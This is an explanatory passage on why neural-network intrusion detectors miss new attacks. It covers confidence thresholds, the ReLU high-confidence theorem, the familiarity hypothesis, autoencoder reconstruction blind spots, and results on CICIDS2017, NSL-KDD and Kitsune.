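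### Missed attacks and misnamed attacks

The harm from a wrong label depends on which label the classifier assigns. If it labels a new attack benign, it raises no alarm and the attack continues. If it labels the attack as another kind of attack, it still raises an alarm, so the security team at least has a reason to investigate.

A wrong label may lead the team to choose the wrong response. Suppose the connection at (9, 2) comes from a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, sending packets very fast and trying a couple of ports on each target. The classifier labels it a flood, so the team may limit or filter incoming traffic, the standard response to a flood, when it should disconnect the infected machine. *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (Cruz, Coleman and colleagues, 2017) separates detecting an attack from identifying its type,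 and argues that defenders need to know the type to decide what to do. A confident wrong label might even be worse than an alarm with no label, because it gives the analyst a reason to stop investigating.

The classifier also gives new but harmless activity a known label. A new backup program with a high packet rate would fall in the flood region and cause a false alarm.

Wrong labels can also be concentrated in a few classes. *From Flows to Functions* (2025) reports on a classifier that identifies smart devices, such as cameras and speakers, from their network traffic. The researchers gave it traffic from 22 device types that were not in its training data. The classifier could reject inputs that matched no known device well, and it rejected ten of the new types more than 99% of the time, but it often accepted nine others as known devices. About 80% of the wrongly accepted traffic was labeled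 as one of two known devices, with 49% assigned to one camera model and 31% to another product. Precision for the camera fell by as much as 0.90, which means that in the worst case nearly all the traffic given that label came from other devices.

These were new devices, not attacks, but the same could happen in an attack classifier if one class occupies a large region where new activity tends to fall. If that class is an attack, such as a flood, analysts may notice a sudden surge in it, but if the class is benign, the errors are hidden among a huge number of correct labels.

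### When classifiers do catch new attacks

Classifiers can sometimes detect a kind of attack they have never trained on, even though they can only assign known labels. This is easiest to see in a detector with only two labels, "benign" and "attack", because "attack" is the correct label for every new attack. Similarly, a classifier of cats and dogs has a correct label for a breed of dog it has never seen.

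Li and Hoiem tested classifiers on unfamiliar images that still belonged to one of the known classes. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 20 breeds of dog and 9 of cat, then tested them on 5 other breeds of dog and 3 of cat. In a second task, networks sorted animals into mammals, birds, fish, and a group of reptiles and amphibians, and the test used species missing from training. The networks were less accurate on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, and many more of their mistakes came with very high confidence.

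The traffic example shows that a detector can generalise to new attacks that share features with known ones. Adding the softmax values for "flood" and "scan" merges them into a single "attack" label. The detector then classifies (9, 2) correctly with near certainty and (4, 4) with probability 0.997. Both attacks have a high packet rate, and (4, 4) also contacts many ports. These two features separated the known attacks from benign traffic. The attack at (0.2, 0.1) and the stolen database have neither feature, and the detector still labels them benign. Merging the labels removed the confusion between kinds of attack, but it also removed the information about which kind occurred and did not help detect the attacks the classifier already missed. Cruz and colleagues similarly conclude that reducing the task to two classes avoids the problem of unseen classes without solving it.

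A classifier can catch a new attack that shares the features that distinguished known attacks from benign activity, as the flood from hijacked cameras would. Training a classifier on more kinds of attack widens the range of new attacks it can catch. If the training data had included data theft, the classifier would have learned a weight for *c* and might have flagged the theft of the database.

But there is less reason to expect shared features among attacks than among dogs. Dog breeds look alike because they are closely related, whereas attacks are grouped by the attacker's intent to harm, which no column in a flow record measures. Scheirer and colleagues quote an adaptation of Tolstoy's line about unhappy families: "each negative example is negative in its own way." Whether a classifier catches a new attack therefore depends on how closely that attack resembles the old ones, and a good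 result on one withheld class is weak evidence of how the classifier will do on the next.

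## Whether low confidence reveals an unseen class

One simple remedy is to leave the classifier unchanged but have the software report "unknown" instead of the label when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. Developers can set the threshold using known data alone, for example at the value that 95% of known inputs exceed. The rule works only if unseen classes tend to get lower confidence than known ones. In the worked example above, a threshold of 0.85 would catch only one of the three new attacks, the one where flood and scan tie.

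Confidence is one of the scores that software can compute from the logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same confidence, 0.67, as logits of 2, 1 and 0. A threshold on the largest logit would distinguish the two cases. Another score, entropy, is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when several classes share it. Some methods divide the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 brings the softmax values closer together.

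Researchers usually compare these scores by AUROC, with unseen classes in place of attacks and known classes in place of benign inputs.

### Confidence far from the training data

Most neural-network classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such a network's confidence approaches 1 as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

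The proof starts from the kind of function these networks compute. Once we fix which units output zero, each layer computes weighted sums plus constants, and so does the network as a whole. There are finitely many units and therefore finitely many on-off patterns, which divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within one region, the logit of class *k* for an input *x* is

logit of class k = v_k · x + a_k

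Here v_k is a list of weights, one per feature, and a_k is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Mathematicians call a function of this form affine, so the network is piecewise affine.

Now multiply *x* by a growing number *t*, so that it moves outwards along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it. A ray that leaves a region can therefore never return, and because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logit of class *k* is *t*(v_k · x) + a_k. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of every other class by a gap that grows in proportion to *t*. Its softmax value is

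1 / (1 + sum over other classes j of exp(a_j − a_k − t(v_k · x − v_j · x)))

As *t* grows, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero, so the value tends to 1.

Suppose three classes have logits 2*t*, 1.5*t* and *t* in the final region. Confidence is 0.51 at *t* = 1, 0.993 at *t* = 10 and 0.99995 at *t* = 20. With a temperature of 10, confidence would still reach 0.993, but at *t* = 100. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because a new input far enough away will have higher confidence than any given known input.

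The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. It holds for "almost any direction" because it excludes rays along which two or more classes tie for the largest v_k · x. Such directions are geometrically rare, but a real attack can lie on one. If a classifier gives a feature zero weight in every logit, all its classes tie along that feature. This is why the classifier's confidence in the worked example stays at 0.91 however large the stolen database is.

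The result concerns softmax confidence, but the largest logit can behave differently. If every logit falls with distance but one falls more slowly than the rest, confidence still tends to 1 while the largest logit keeps dropping, so a threshold on that logit would eventually reject the input. If the largest logit instead rises with distance, as the logit for a flood attack might rise with packet rate, neither a confidence threshold nor a logit threshold would reject the input.

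Not all classifiers behave this way. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on training examples, and each bump fades with the squared distance from its centre:

logit of class k = sum over training examples i of w_ki × exp(−γ × squared distance from x to example i)

Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of *K* classes gets a softmax value near 1/*K*. Hein and colleagues also calculate how far is far enough. Let *W* be the largest total difference between two classes' weights. Every softmax value is within ε of 1/*K* once the squared distance to the nearest training example is at least

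(1/γ) × log(W / log(1 + Kε))

With three classes, γ = 1, *W* = 10 and ε = 0.01, that distance is about 2.4. Beyond it, any threshold above 0.35 would reject every input. This guarantee helps against attacks that look extreme, but it does not cover attacks close to the training data.

### Features with a fixed range

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and it gives no bound on how large they must be before confidence becomes high. Image pixels are usually numbers between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues tested whether scaling up an image could still lead to high confidence within that range. They multiplied each image of random noise by a growing factor until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence, and recorded the factor. They then forced the pixels back into the range from 0 to 1 and counted how many images still got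 confidence above 95%.

| Training images | Median factor needed | Above 95% confidence after return to the 0–1 range |
|--|--|--|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| Objects in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| Objects in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 9.9 | 99.8% |

With a fixed range, high confidence is therefore no longer guaranteed, but it can still occur. These images were chosen to fool the classifier, however, and ordinary noise was less of a problem. The digit classifier's confidence averaged 0.46 on noise and 0.99 on real digits, although the CIFAR-10 classifier still averaged 0.83 on noise.

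The team also tried training the networks to have low confidence on noise. For each noise image, they searched for a nearby version that gave the highest confidence, then trained the network to treat all classes as equally likely for that version. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, this raised the AUROC against house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981. Against CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images, the AUROC hardly changed, from 0.856 to 0.852, so lowering confidence far from the training data did not help detect unseen classes that resembled it.

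Flow features such as bytes sent have no natural upper limit. Developers often rescale them so that the smallest training value becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, but later values can still exceed 1. If the largest transfer in the training data was 50 megabytes, a theft of 1 gigabyte gets a value of about 20. The theorem still applies, but it does not establish whether 20 is far enough to produce high confidence.

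Software can also clip the values, setting anything above 1 to 1. This limits the inputs, but it gives the theft the same value on that feature as an ordinary 50-megabyte transfer, removing evidence that the connection was unusual. Taking natural logarithms instead brings extreme flows closer to ordinary ones but keeps them distinguishable, since a transfer 20 times larger adds only about 3 to the feature before any rescaling.

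### Which label applies, and whether any does

Hein and colleagues' theorem is about extreme inputs, but confidence can also mislead about ordinary ones. Li and colleagues argue that it measures the wrong thing. Low confidence means that no known label scores clearly above the others, which doesn't establish whether the input belongs to a known class. An input from a known class can get low confidence, and one from an unseen class can get high confidence.

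A classifier can have low confidence in a known input because the input is ambiguous. Some photographs in ImageNet contain objects from several of its categories, so more than one label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues tried to distinguish these photographs from images of unseen classes, the AUROC was only around 0.6. An intrusion dataset could cause the same problem if it has separate classes for floods from two similar tools. The classifier might split its probability evenly between them, and a confidence threshold of 0.6 would then reject familiar floods as unknown.

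An unseen input can also fall clearly on one side of a boundary between known classes. When the researchers tested their example of cars, trucks and dogs on a small network, it labelled many dogs as trucks, with about the same range of confidence as for real trucks, so no threshold could separate the two groups. Similarly, with large networks trained on ImageNet, every logit-based score did little better than chance at detecting pictures of striped textures.

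Across 14 ImageNet networks and three collections of unseen images, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted an average of 66.5% of the unseen ones. This figure is the paper's FPR@95, which counts unseen inputs that pass as known, so it is not comparable with the FPR@95 defined earlier, which counts false alarms.

A possible alternative is to ignore the logits and look at the features the network computes just before them. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the average of a known class, taking into account how much each feature normally varies and how features vary together. If the features are unrelated, the squared distance is the sum of

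(feature value − class average)² / variance of the feature

A difference of 2 adds 4 to the sum if the feature's variance is 1, but only 0.25 if the variance is 16. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest class. This score barely beat chance at picking out dogs in the earlier experiment with aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified its three known classes with 95% accuracy, so poor training doesn't explain the failure.

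One of the ImageNet networks' two weaknesses was the loss of information described earlier, which limits how well any simple score can work with the same features. Even the largest network tested, trained on images from across the internet, fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect separation on the hardest collection.

The Mahalanobis distance fell short of even that limit because it also counted many features that were irrelevant to the difference. When the researchers used the unseen images to choose the most useful combinations of features, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best choice for one collection made detection worse on others. A security team would have the same difficulty, since the features that reveal data theft may be useless for detecting a worm, and the team can't know which kind of attack is coming.

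Another common suggestion is to train several networks and check whether they disagree. Li and colleagues object that such disagreement reflects a shortage of training data, so with enough examples of the known classes, the networks should agree even about an input from none of them. In practice, disagreement can still be informative. When *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* compared scores on photographs of animals and plants, disagreement among five networks worked best for the unseen categories least related to the training species, while the largest logit worked best for closely related ones.

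### Evidence that low confidence is informative

Li and colleagues show that confidence offers no guarantee, but it can still be useful on average. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on some classes of standard datasets and withheld the rest for testing. Classifiers that were more accurate on known classes were also better at rejecting unseen ones, with a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Across different kinds of network trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unseen classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

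Better training alone produced large gains in detecting unseen classes. On one benchmark with 20 known classes and 180 unseen ones, the usual confidence threshold had an AUROC of 0.577 in earlier work. Longer training, more varied alterations of the training images and other standard improvements raised it to 0.827, and using the largest logit instead of confidence raised it to 0.830. On average across six benchmarks, the largest-logit method did about as well as a much more elaborate one designed for open-set recognition, once both had the improved training. Some of the field's apparent progress may therefore have come from better classifiers.

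The researchers suggest that calibration explains the correlation. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. Training with cross-entropy should improve calibration, and a well-calibrated classifier should have low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. This explanation is only partial, because it covers calibration only on inputs from known classes. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on floods, scans and benign traffic and still label a new attack benign with confidence near 1.

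Unseen classes are also much harder to detect when they closely resemble the known ones. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on 100 bird species and tested it on others. The AUROC was 0.883 for the least similar species and 0.793 for the more similar ones. In a separate ImageNet test, increasing the number of unseen classes from one thousand to ten thousand lowered the AUROC by only about 0.006. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* reports an AUROC of 0.68 for unseen bird species from the same genus as a species in the training data. It also describes a training method that discouraged the network from learning features shared by related species. Up to a point, this improved the detection of closely related unseen species while reducing accuracy on the known ones.

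*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) later compared methods on nine common image datasets. The largest logit and a related score that combines all the logits tended to do best. Both scores depend on the overall size of the network's feature values, which was larger for known classes than for unseen ones, while softmax discards much of this information.

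These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' criticism. On ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues' largest-logit score had an AUROC of 0.787 for dissimilar unseen classes and 0.728 for similar ones. Both are far better than chance, but a threshold that keeps most known images could still miss most unseen ones. Li and colleagues also found that more accurate ImageNet networks generally had higher AUROC, although the relationship was less regular among the best networks. Confidence can help an analyst rank suspicious inputs, but it does not reliably show whether an input belongs to a new class.

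### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis offers a more direct explanation of why the largest logit works. It holds that classifiers react to missing familiar features and hardly at all to new ones. Suppose a truck image activates five features that each add 2 to the truck logit, for a total of 10. An unseen object that activates only three of them gets a truck logit of 6, even if the network has no feature for what makes the object new.

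The earlier counts of active features came from a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They fit the hypothesis, but the missing features might have described the background instead of the object. Dietterich and Guyer tested this possibility by blurring images.

They trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and withheld seven others, including cats and cars. In pictures of known objects, they blurred the object heavily and left the background sharp. If blurring made a feature less active, they concluded that the feature responded to the presence of something in the object. They then multiplied each feature's activity by its weight to find how much it added to a logit, and compared these contributions for unseen objects with the average for known ones.

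In the unseen image with the lowest top logit, the logit dropped by about 7.5, and 6.2 of that drop came from features that had positive weights and responded to an object's presence. Features of this kind also explained nearly all the variation in the novelty score across all 857 unseen images. In the images that looked least novel, these features were more active than average, which raised the logit and made the unseen object look familiar.

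The experiment supports the proposed mechanism, but the detector did not separate known from unseen objects very well, with an AUROC of 0.671. Blurring the known objects lowered this to 0.540. A known object that is mostly obscured therefore looks almost as unfamiliar to the detector as a new one. Similarly, if a network sensor records only the last few seconds of a flood, the resulting row might lack the usual features, and the classifier could reject a known attack as unknown.

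The hypothesis also predicts that the largest logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance, because each logit concentrates on the features relevant to its class. The AUROC values agree:

| Test | Largest logit | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|--|--|--|--|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 unseen classes | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 known and 10 unseen | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette, 6 known and 4 unseen | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
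| ImageNet, dissimilar unseen classes | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, similar unseen classes | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

On ImageNette, a small set of ImageNet classes, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance, so unseen classes tended to get more normal scores than known ones.

In the CIFAR-100 test, adding 80 more classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score still used only the logits of the ten original classes. Learning to distinguish more classes had apparently given the network more specific features, which unseen objects were less likely to activate by accident.

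The weakness that matters most for security appears when familiar and new features occur together. Dietterich and Guyer predict that a picture containing both a known object and a new one will get a high logit, because the known object activates all its usual features. In the truck example, adding a strange object beside the truck leaves the five truck features active and the logit at 10. The new object goes unnoticed unless it reduces the truck logit.

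An attack that combines familiar features with one new feature should therefore look familiar. If an intruder floods a server while copying out a database, the flood features can produce a confident "flood" label. The security team gets an alarm but no sign of the theft. If the intruder hides the theft in what otherwise looks like normal web browsing, the familiar features point to "benign" and there may be no alarm. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects in an image and scoring each one. The nearest equivalent in network security would be to score individual connections as well as whole sessions, but this fails when the familiar and new behaviour share one connection.

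An attacker can also add familiar features on purpose. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* confirmed that an attacker who knows the network's parameters can easily raise the largest logit for an image of an unseen class by making small, calculated changes to the image.

### From images to network traffic

Nearly all these experiments used images, so their AUROC values do not estimate how well a threshold would work on flows. The mathematics applies to flows more readily. Hein and colleagues' theorem covers any ReLU classifier with unbounded inputs, and flow features are often less restricted than pixels. Li and colleagues' distinction between an uncertain label and an unseen class does not depend on the type of data.

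The familiarity hypothesis is harder to transfer, because a connection can look benign simply because it lacks familiar attack features. A new attack without those features may then keep a high benign logit and pass the threshold. The hypothesis would apply better to a classifier that had learned positive features of normal activity, such as the regular timing of a backup. Dietterich and Guyer's result with extra classes suggests that training on separate labels for backups, web browsing and email, instead of a single benign class, might help a classifier learn such features, but this would require much more detailed labels.

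Some evidence from network traffic is encouraging. *NetMamba+* (2026) tests a traffic classifier on unknown applications, attacks, virtual private networks and malware. The classifier rejects an input when the entropy of its temperature-scaled softmax values is too high. With a suitable temperature, the best AUROC was 0.9825, well above most of the image results.

The known traffic in all four tests came from one dataset, CipherSpectrum. Traffic from another source can differ in equipment, software and recording methods as well as in class, and any of these differences might lower the classifier's confidence. An attack on the network where the training data were recorded would lack many of the differences unrelated to class. Choosing the temperature is also easier for benchmark researchers, who have examples of the unknown traffic, than for a company preparing for an attack that nobody has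 recorded.

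## Detecting attacks by reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. It does not learn classes, unlike the networks used with confidence thresholds, which train only to tell known classes apart. For intrusion detection, an autoencoder usually trains on benign traffic alone, and the anomaly score is its reconstruction error, the difference between an input and its rebuilt version.

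### How an autoencoder scores a flow

*Utilising Deep Learning Techniques for Effective Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Hindy, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020) describes a small autoencoder for network flows. Its input is 18 numbers, one for each feature of a flow. The first half of the network, the encoder, reduces them to 15 numbers and then to nine. The narrow middle layer that holds these nine is called the bottleneck, and its values are the flow's code. The second half, the decoder, expands the code to 15 numbers and then back to 18, one for each original feature.

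The usual measure of how well this worked is the mean squared error:

error = sum over features of (original value − rebuilt value)² / number of features

If a flow with three features is (0.5, −1.0, 0.2) and the network returns (0.4, −0.8, 0.2), the squared differences are 0.01, 0.04 and 0, and the error is their mean, about 0.017. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this error on benign flows. Each flow is its own target, so the calculation needs no labels. A new flow goes through the encoder and decoder once, and the system raises an alarm if the error exceeds a threshold. Developers often set this threshold from the errors on benign flows.

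The bottleneck stops the network from copying its input. To describe 18 features with nine numbers, the network has to use regularities in benign traffic. For example, bytes sent usually rise with packets sent, so the code doesn't need to store both in full. If an attack breaks that pattern, the decoder should still return values that follow it, so the error should be large.

The method therefore depends on the assumption that the network reconstructs poorly whatever it did not learn to reconstruct. Training lowers the error on benign flows but does nothing to raise it on other flows, much as a classifier's training leaves its outputs unconstrained away from the data.

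Even benign traffic can be hard for a model to learn. In tests on CICIDS2017 data, *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* (2026) found that an autoencoder did poorly with 1,000 or 5,000 benign training samples and much better with 10,000 or more. *FALCON-C* (2026), which covers networks of connected vehicles, reports errors below 0.5 for most benign flows but about 1.6 for a small group of them, although that group was in the training data. Training on rare normal activity therefore doesn't always keep it from looking anomalous.

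Variants of the autoencoder change the input or the layers but still use reconstruction error as the score. An LSTM autoencoder reconstructs a sequence, so it can give a high error to familiar events in an unfamiliar order. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) test one that takes windows of 30 consecutive sensor readings. A convolutional autoencoder applies the same small filters across a grid, which suits images. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and has to return the clean original.

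### The diagonal example

Suppose each flow has two features, packets sent and packets received, both rescaled so that zero is typical. In normal traffic the two always match and run from −2 to 2, so every normal flow lies on a diagonal line. A linear autoencoder with a single number in its bottleneck can store the average and return it twice:

code = (x₁ + x₂) / 2, rebuilt flow = (code, code)

| Flow | Code | Rebuilt flow | Error |
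|--|--|--|--|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (100, 100) | 100 | (100, 100) | 0 |
| (101, 99) | 100 | (100, 100) | 1 |

Each value in (2, 0) is within its normal range, but the combination is new, so the model rebuilds it with an error, as intended. The flow (100, 100) is far from all the training data, yet the model rebuilds it perfectly because it lies on the same line. The model would therefore flag a one-sided flood but not an enormous transfer that kept the usual balance of packets.

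Bouman and Heskes prove that the same thing happens with any number of features, building on work by Bourlard and Kamp from 1988. They start with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most and keeps the first few. Let the columns of a matrix V be those directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. A flow x, written as a row with the averages subtracted, has the code xV, and the rebuilt flow is xVVᵀ. Now choose any code c and let a = cVᵀ. Since VᵀV is the identity matrix,

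aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

so the error for a is zero. Such points can be as far from the data as one likes. Take a training point at the edge of the data, drop it onto the flat surface that the kept directions span, and move outwards along that surface. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new point is at least as far from the training point as the length of the move, and the surface has no edge. If the move points away from the rest of the data, the distance to every other training point grows too.

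A linear autoencoder trained to the optimum gives the same result. Its encoder weights are VC for some invertible matrix C and its decoder weights are C⁻¹Vᵀ, so C cancels and the rebuilt flow is xVVᵀ.

The proof does not establish how often real attacks land on this surface. With 18 features and nine directions kept, a randomly placed attack would almost certainly have some component in the other nine directions, and that component would usually be large if the attack were far from the data. The danger comes mainly from attacks that exaggerate normal relationships between features without breaking them.

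### Nonlinear networks

Most autoencoders are not linear, but adding ReLU units doesn't necessarily help. In the diagonal example, the network can add 2 before the ReLU and subtract it afterwards:

code = ReLU((x₁ + x₂) / 2 + 2), rebuilt flow = (code − 2, code − 2)

This network rebuilds every normal flow exactly. At (100, 100) the unit is still active, the code is 102, and the error is still zero. At (−100, −100) the unit outputs zero and the network returns (−2, −2), for an error of 9,604. The nonlinear step therefore exposes extreme points at only one end of the line. Bouman and Heskes suspect that larger networks behave similarly because a ReLU network becomes linear far enough out, which is also the reason behind Hein and colleagues' theorem. The encoder and decoder may not match exactly out there, and the error would then eventually grow.

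They checked this on artificial datasets with two features, using networks with a single number in the bottleneck. With one cluster of normal points, a ReLU network almost perfectly reconstructed points in an area well outside the cluster, with lower errors than in much of the cluster itself. Points scattered along a curve produced even larger such areas. With two clusters, the network also reconstructed points in the empty space between them.

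Sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, did better. On the single cluster, the area of low error ended where the data did. But with two clusters, points in a band between them had lower error than many normal points. Sigmoids also make deep networks harder to train.

The image experiments used handwritten digits and a convolutional autoencoder that compressed each image to a code of two numbers. Bouman and Heskes trained it on the digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched for codes with low reconstruction error and decoded them. One code, well away from those of the training images, produced a shape that resembled none of the three digits. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. (These figures are evidently sums over pixels, since an average over values between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1.) A network trained on the digits 0 and 1 reconstructed a blend of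 the two with an error of 0.022, compared with 1.61 for its best training image.

One low-error region produced a 1 drawn at an unusual slant, which a user would probably want the detector to accept, so not every such region was a fault. The problem depended on the choice of digits and on the random starting weights. Some regions disappeared after one pass through the data and came back after the next.

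These results show that ordinary networks can have serious blind spots, but not how common they are. Bouman and Heskes deliberately looked for failures among images produced by the decoder, which the network is more likely to be able to rebuild. An attacker might also search for blind spots, and a security team testing on a few known attacks could easily miss them. Bouman and Heskes recommend that users run such a search on their own detector before trusting it. For larger bottlenecks, where a grid search is impractical, they suggest using an optimisation method to find codes that decode to well-rebuilt anomalies.

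### Proposed remedies

The simplest proposed fix for missed anomalies is a smaller bottleneck. Several researchers have blamed these misses on networks that learn to copy any input, and a 2024 analysis by Cai and colleagues showed that a small enough bottleneck prevents such copying. Bouman and Heskes accept this but note that their digit networks still missed anomalies with only two numbers in the bottleneck. The bottleneck in the diagonal example also cannot be made any smaller.

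A memory module restricts the decoder more directly. The network stores a set of typical normal codes and rebuilds every input from them. This should work against (100, 100), because no stored code is near 100. Bouman and Heskes agree that a memory module limits reconstruction far from the data, but they say it severely reduces the network's ability to rebuild normal data and makes training considerably more complex.

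Other methods keep the ordinary decoder and also check whether the code is unusual, by its distance from the average normal code or by how densely normal codes surround it. In the diagonal example, this would catch (100, 100) by its code and (2, 0) by its error. But the encoder can give many inputs the same code, and the blend of 0 and 1 had a code right between those of the two normal classes. Bouman and Heskes conclude that checking distance or density in the space of codes does not always work.

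Some methods address the gap in training directly by using artificial anomalies. One adds noise to normal examples and trains the network to return the originals, so that it learns not to reproduce the noise. Bouman and Heskes call the benchmark results promising, but the studies did not measure how much of the gain came from fewer blind spots far from the data. A related method searches for small changes to normal examples and trains the encoder to ignore them. Bouman and Heskes are more doubtful about this one, because anomalies can still have codes close to those of normal examples. They think better of a 2021 design whose training objective limits reconstruction outside the training data.

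A detector can also use reconstruction error as one of several signals. *Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT* (Pasdar, Kasra Kermanshahi and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside a classifier in a system for military networks. The system reached up to 83.16% accuracy on attack types absent from its supervised training. It also adapted to local traffic after deployment, so we can't tell from this figure how much the autoencoder contributed.

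### Early results on network traffic

In 2020, Hindy and colleagues ran an early test of how these detectors respond to each kind of attack. They used CICIDS2017, five days of traffic from a laboratory network, and trained the autoencoder on 75% of the benign flows. They used the remaining benign flows to measure false alarms and treated each attack class in turn as a zero-day attack. Before training, they dropped features strongly correlated with others and rescaled the rest, using only benign data for both steps.

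They compared the autoencoder with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the benign data. The published table for that method appears to be misaligned. Its figure for guessing passwords on a file server (FTP) exactly matches the share of benign flows that the method flagged. Its figure for one infiltration attack, 38.89%, is 7/18, which fits SQL injection because the autoencoder's results for SQL injection are all multiples of 1/18. Each figure therefore seems to belong to the class one row above, which leaves no figure for port scans. The table below makes that correction and gives the percentage of flows that each detector flagged.

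| Traffic | Autoencoder, threshold 0.15 | Autoencoder, threshold 0.10 | Autoencoder, threshold 0.05 | One-class support vector machine |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Benign (false alarms) | 4.8 | 9.5 | 18.9 | 10.2 |
| Hulk flood | 98.2 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Distributed flood | 92.2 | 97.9 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Port scan | 28.4 | 75.2 | 98.5 | missing |
| Password guessing, SSH | 8.4 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 7.7 |
| Password guessing, FTP | 5.3 | 6.7 | 82.8 | 79.5 |
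| Password guessing, web | 10.0 | 82.0 | 85.4 | 9.6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 11.3 | 96.4 | 99.5 | 5.8 |
| Botnet | 17.8 | 37.2 | 66.9 | 59.3 |
| SlowHTTPTest | 24.0 | 28.1 | 39.0 | 39.4 |
| Heartbleed | 28.9 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 21.1 |
| SQL injection | 16.7 | 22.2 | 27.8 | 38.9 |

The autoencoder detects the big floods at any of these thresholds. It mostly misses Heartbleed, SQL injection and SlowHTTPTest, which ties up a web server with slow requests. These attacks can look ordinary in flow statistics.

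In the middle rows, lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raises detection of SSH password guessing from 8% to 78%, but detection of FTP password guessing barely changes until the threshold reaches 0.05. Attack tools produce repetitive traffic, so most flows from one tool probably have nearly the same error, and a threshold catches either most of them or hardly any. Benign data alone does not indicate how large the next attack's errors will be.

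Hindy and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are better suited to complex attacks, while one-class support vector machines work for distinctive ones. With the rows corrected, at roughly 10% false alarms, the autoencoder is far ahead on SSH and web attacks but far behind on FTP. At roughly 20%, it is ahead or within two percentage points on every class where the two can be compared except SQL injection, where it detects two fewer of the 18 flows. The abstract's figure of 75–98% detection on this dataset leaves out the classes that the autoencoder mostly missed.

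*A Case Study on Using Deep Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Fernández and Xu, 2019) used a much stricter threshold on the same dataset. Its autoencoder flagged only 0.013% of benign flows but missed 76.7% of attacks.

Hindy and colleagues got better results on NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of the 1999 contest data. Their autoencoder had 122 inputs and a bottleneck of 60, and used the average absolute difference as its error. At a threshold of 0.25, it flagged 15.6% of normal connections in the test file, and the one-class support vector machine flagged 15.3% at its closest setting. Both caught every probe and about 95% of denial-of-service attacks. The autoencoder caught 96.5% of attempts to gain access from outside and 89.2% of attempts by ordinary users to gain full control, while the support vector machine caught 90.3% and 83.8%. The published autoencoder results for a threshold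 of 0.2 repeated those for 0.3. The corrected version of *Utilising Deep Learning Techniques for Effective Zero-Day Attack Detection* shows that at 0.2 the autoencoder caught all of the attempts to gain full control and flagged 19.1% of normal connections.

The researchers attribute the two methods' similar results to the limited number and variety of attacks in NSL-KDD. These results are therefore weak evidence of how either method would perform on a modern network.

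### Kitsune

Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) designed *Kitsune* to run on a cheap router, which can't store an hour of traffic or train a large network. The detector scores individual packets, uses many small autoencoders instead of one large one, and trains on each packet only once.

A single packet carries little information, so Kitsune describes each one by 115 statistics about recent traffic from the same sender and between the same two machines, such as average packet size, packet count and the delays between packets. For each stream, it stores a few running totals instead of the old packets, and multiplies them by 2^(−λt) after *t* seconds. With λ = 1, a packet's influence halves every second, and with λ = 0.01 it halves every 100 seconds. Kitsune uses five values of λ to summarize the traffic over periods ranging from roughly the last tenth of a second to the last minute.

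The system then goes through three stages:

1. It measures which of the 115 statistics rise and fall together in the first packets, and groups the correlated ones, up to a maximum size that the user sets.
2. It creates a small autoencoder for each group. Every new packet passes through all of them, each one adjusts its weights once, and the system discards the packet. A final autoencoder learns to rebuild the list of errors from the small ones.
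3. After a set time, learning stops. From then on, the final autoencoder's error is the packet's anomaly score.

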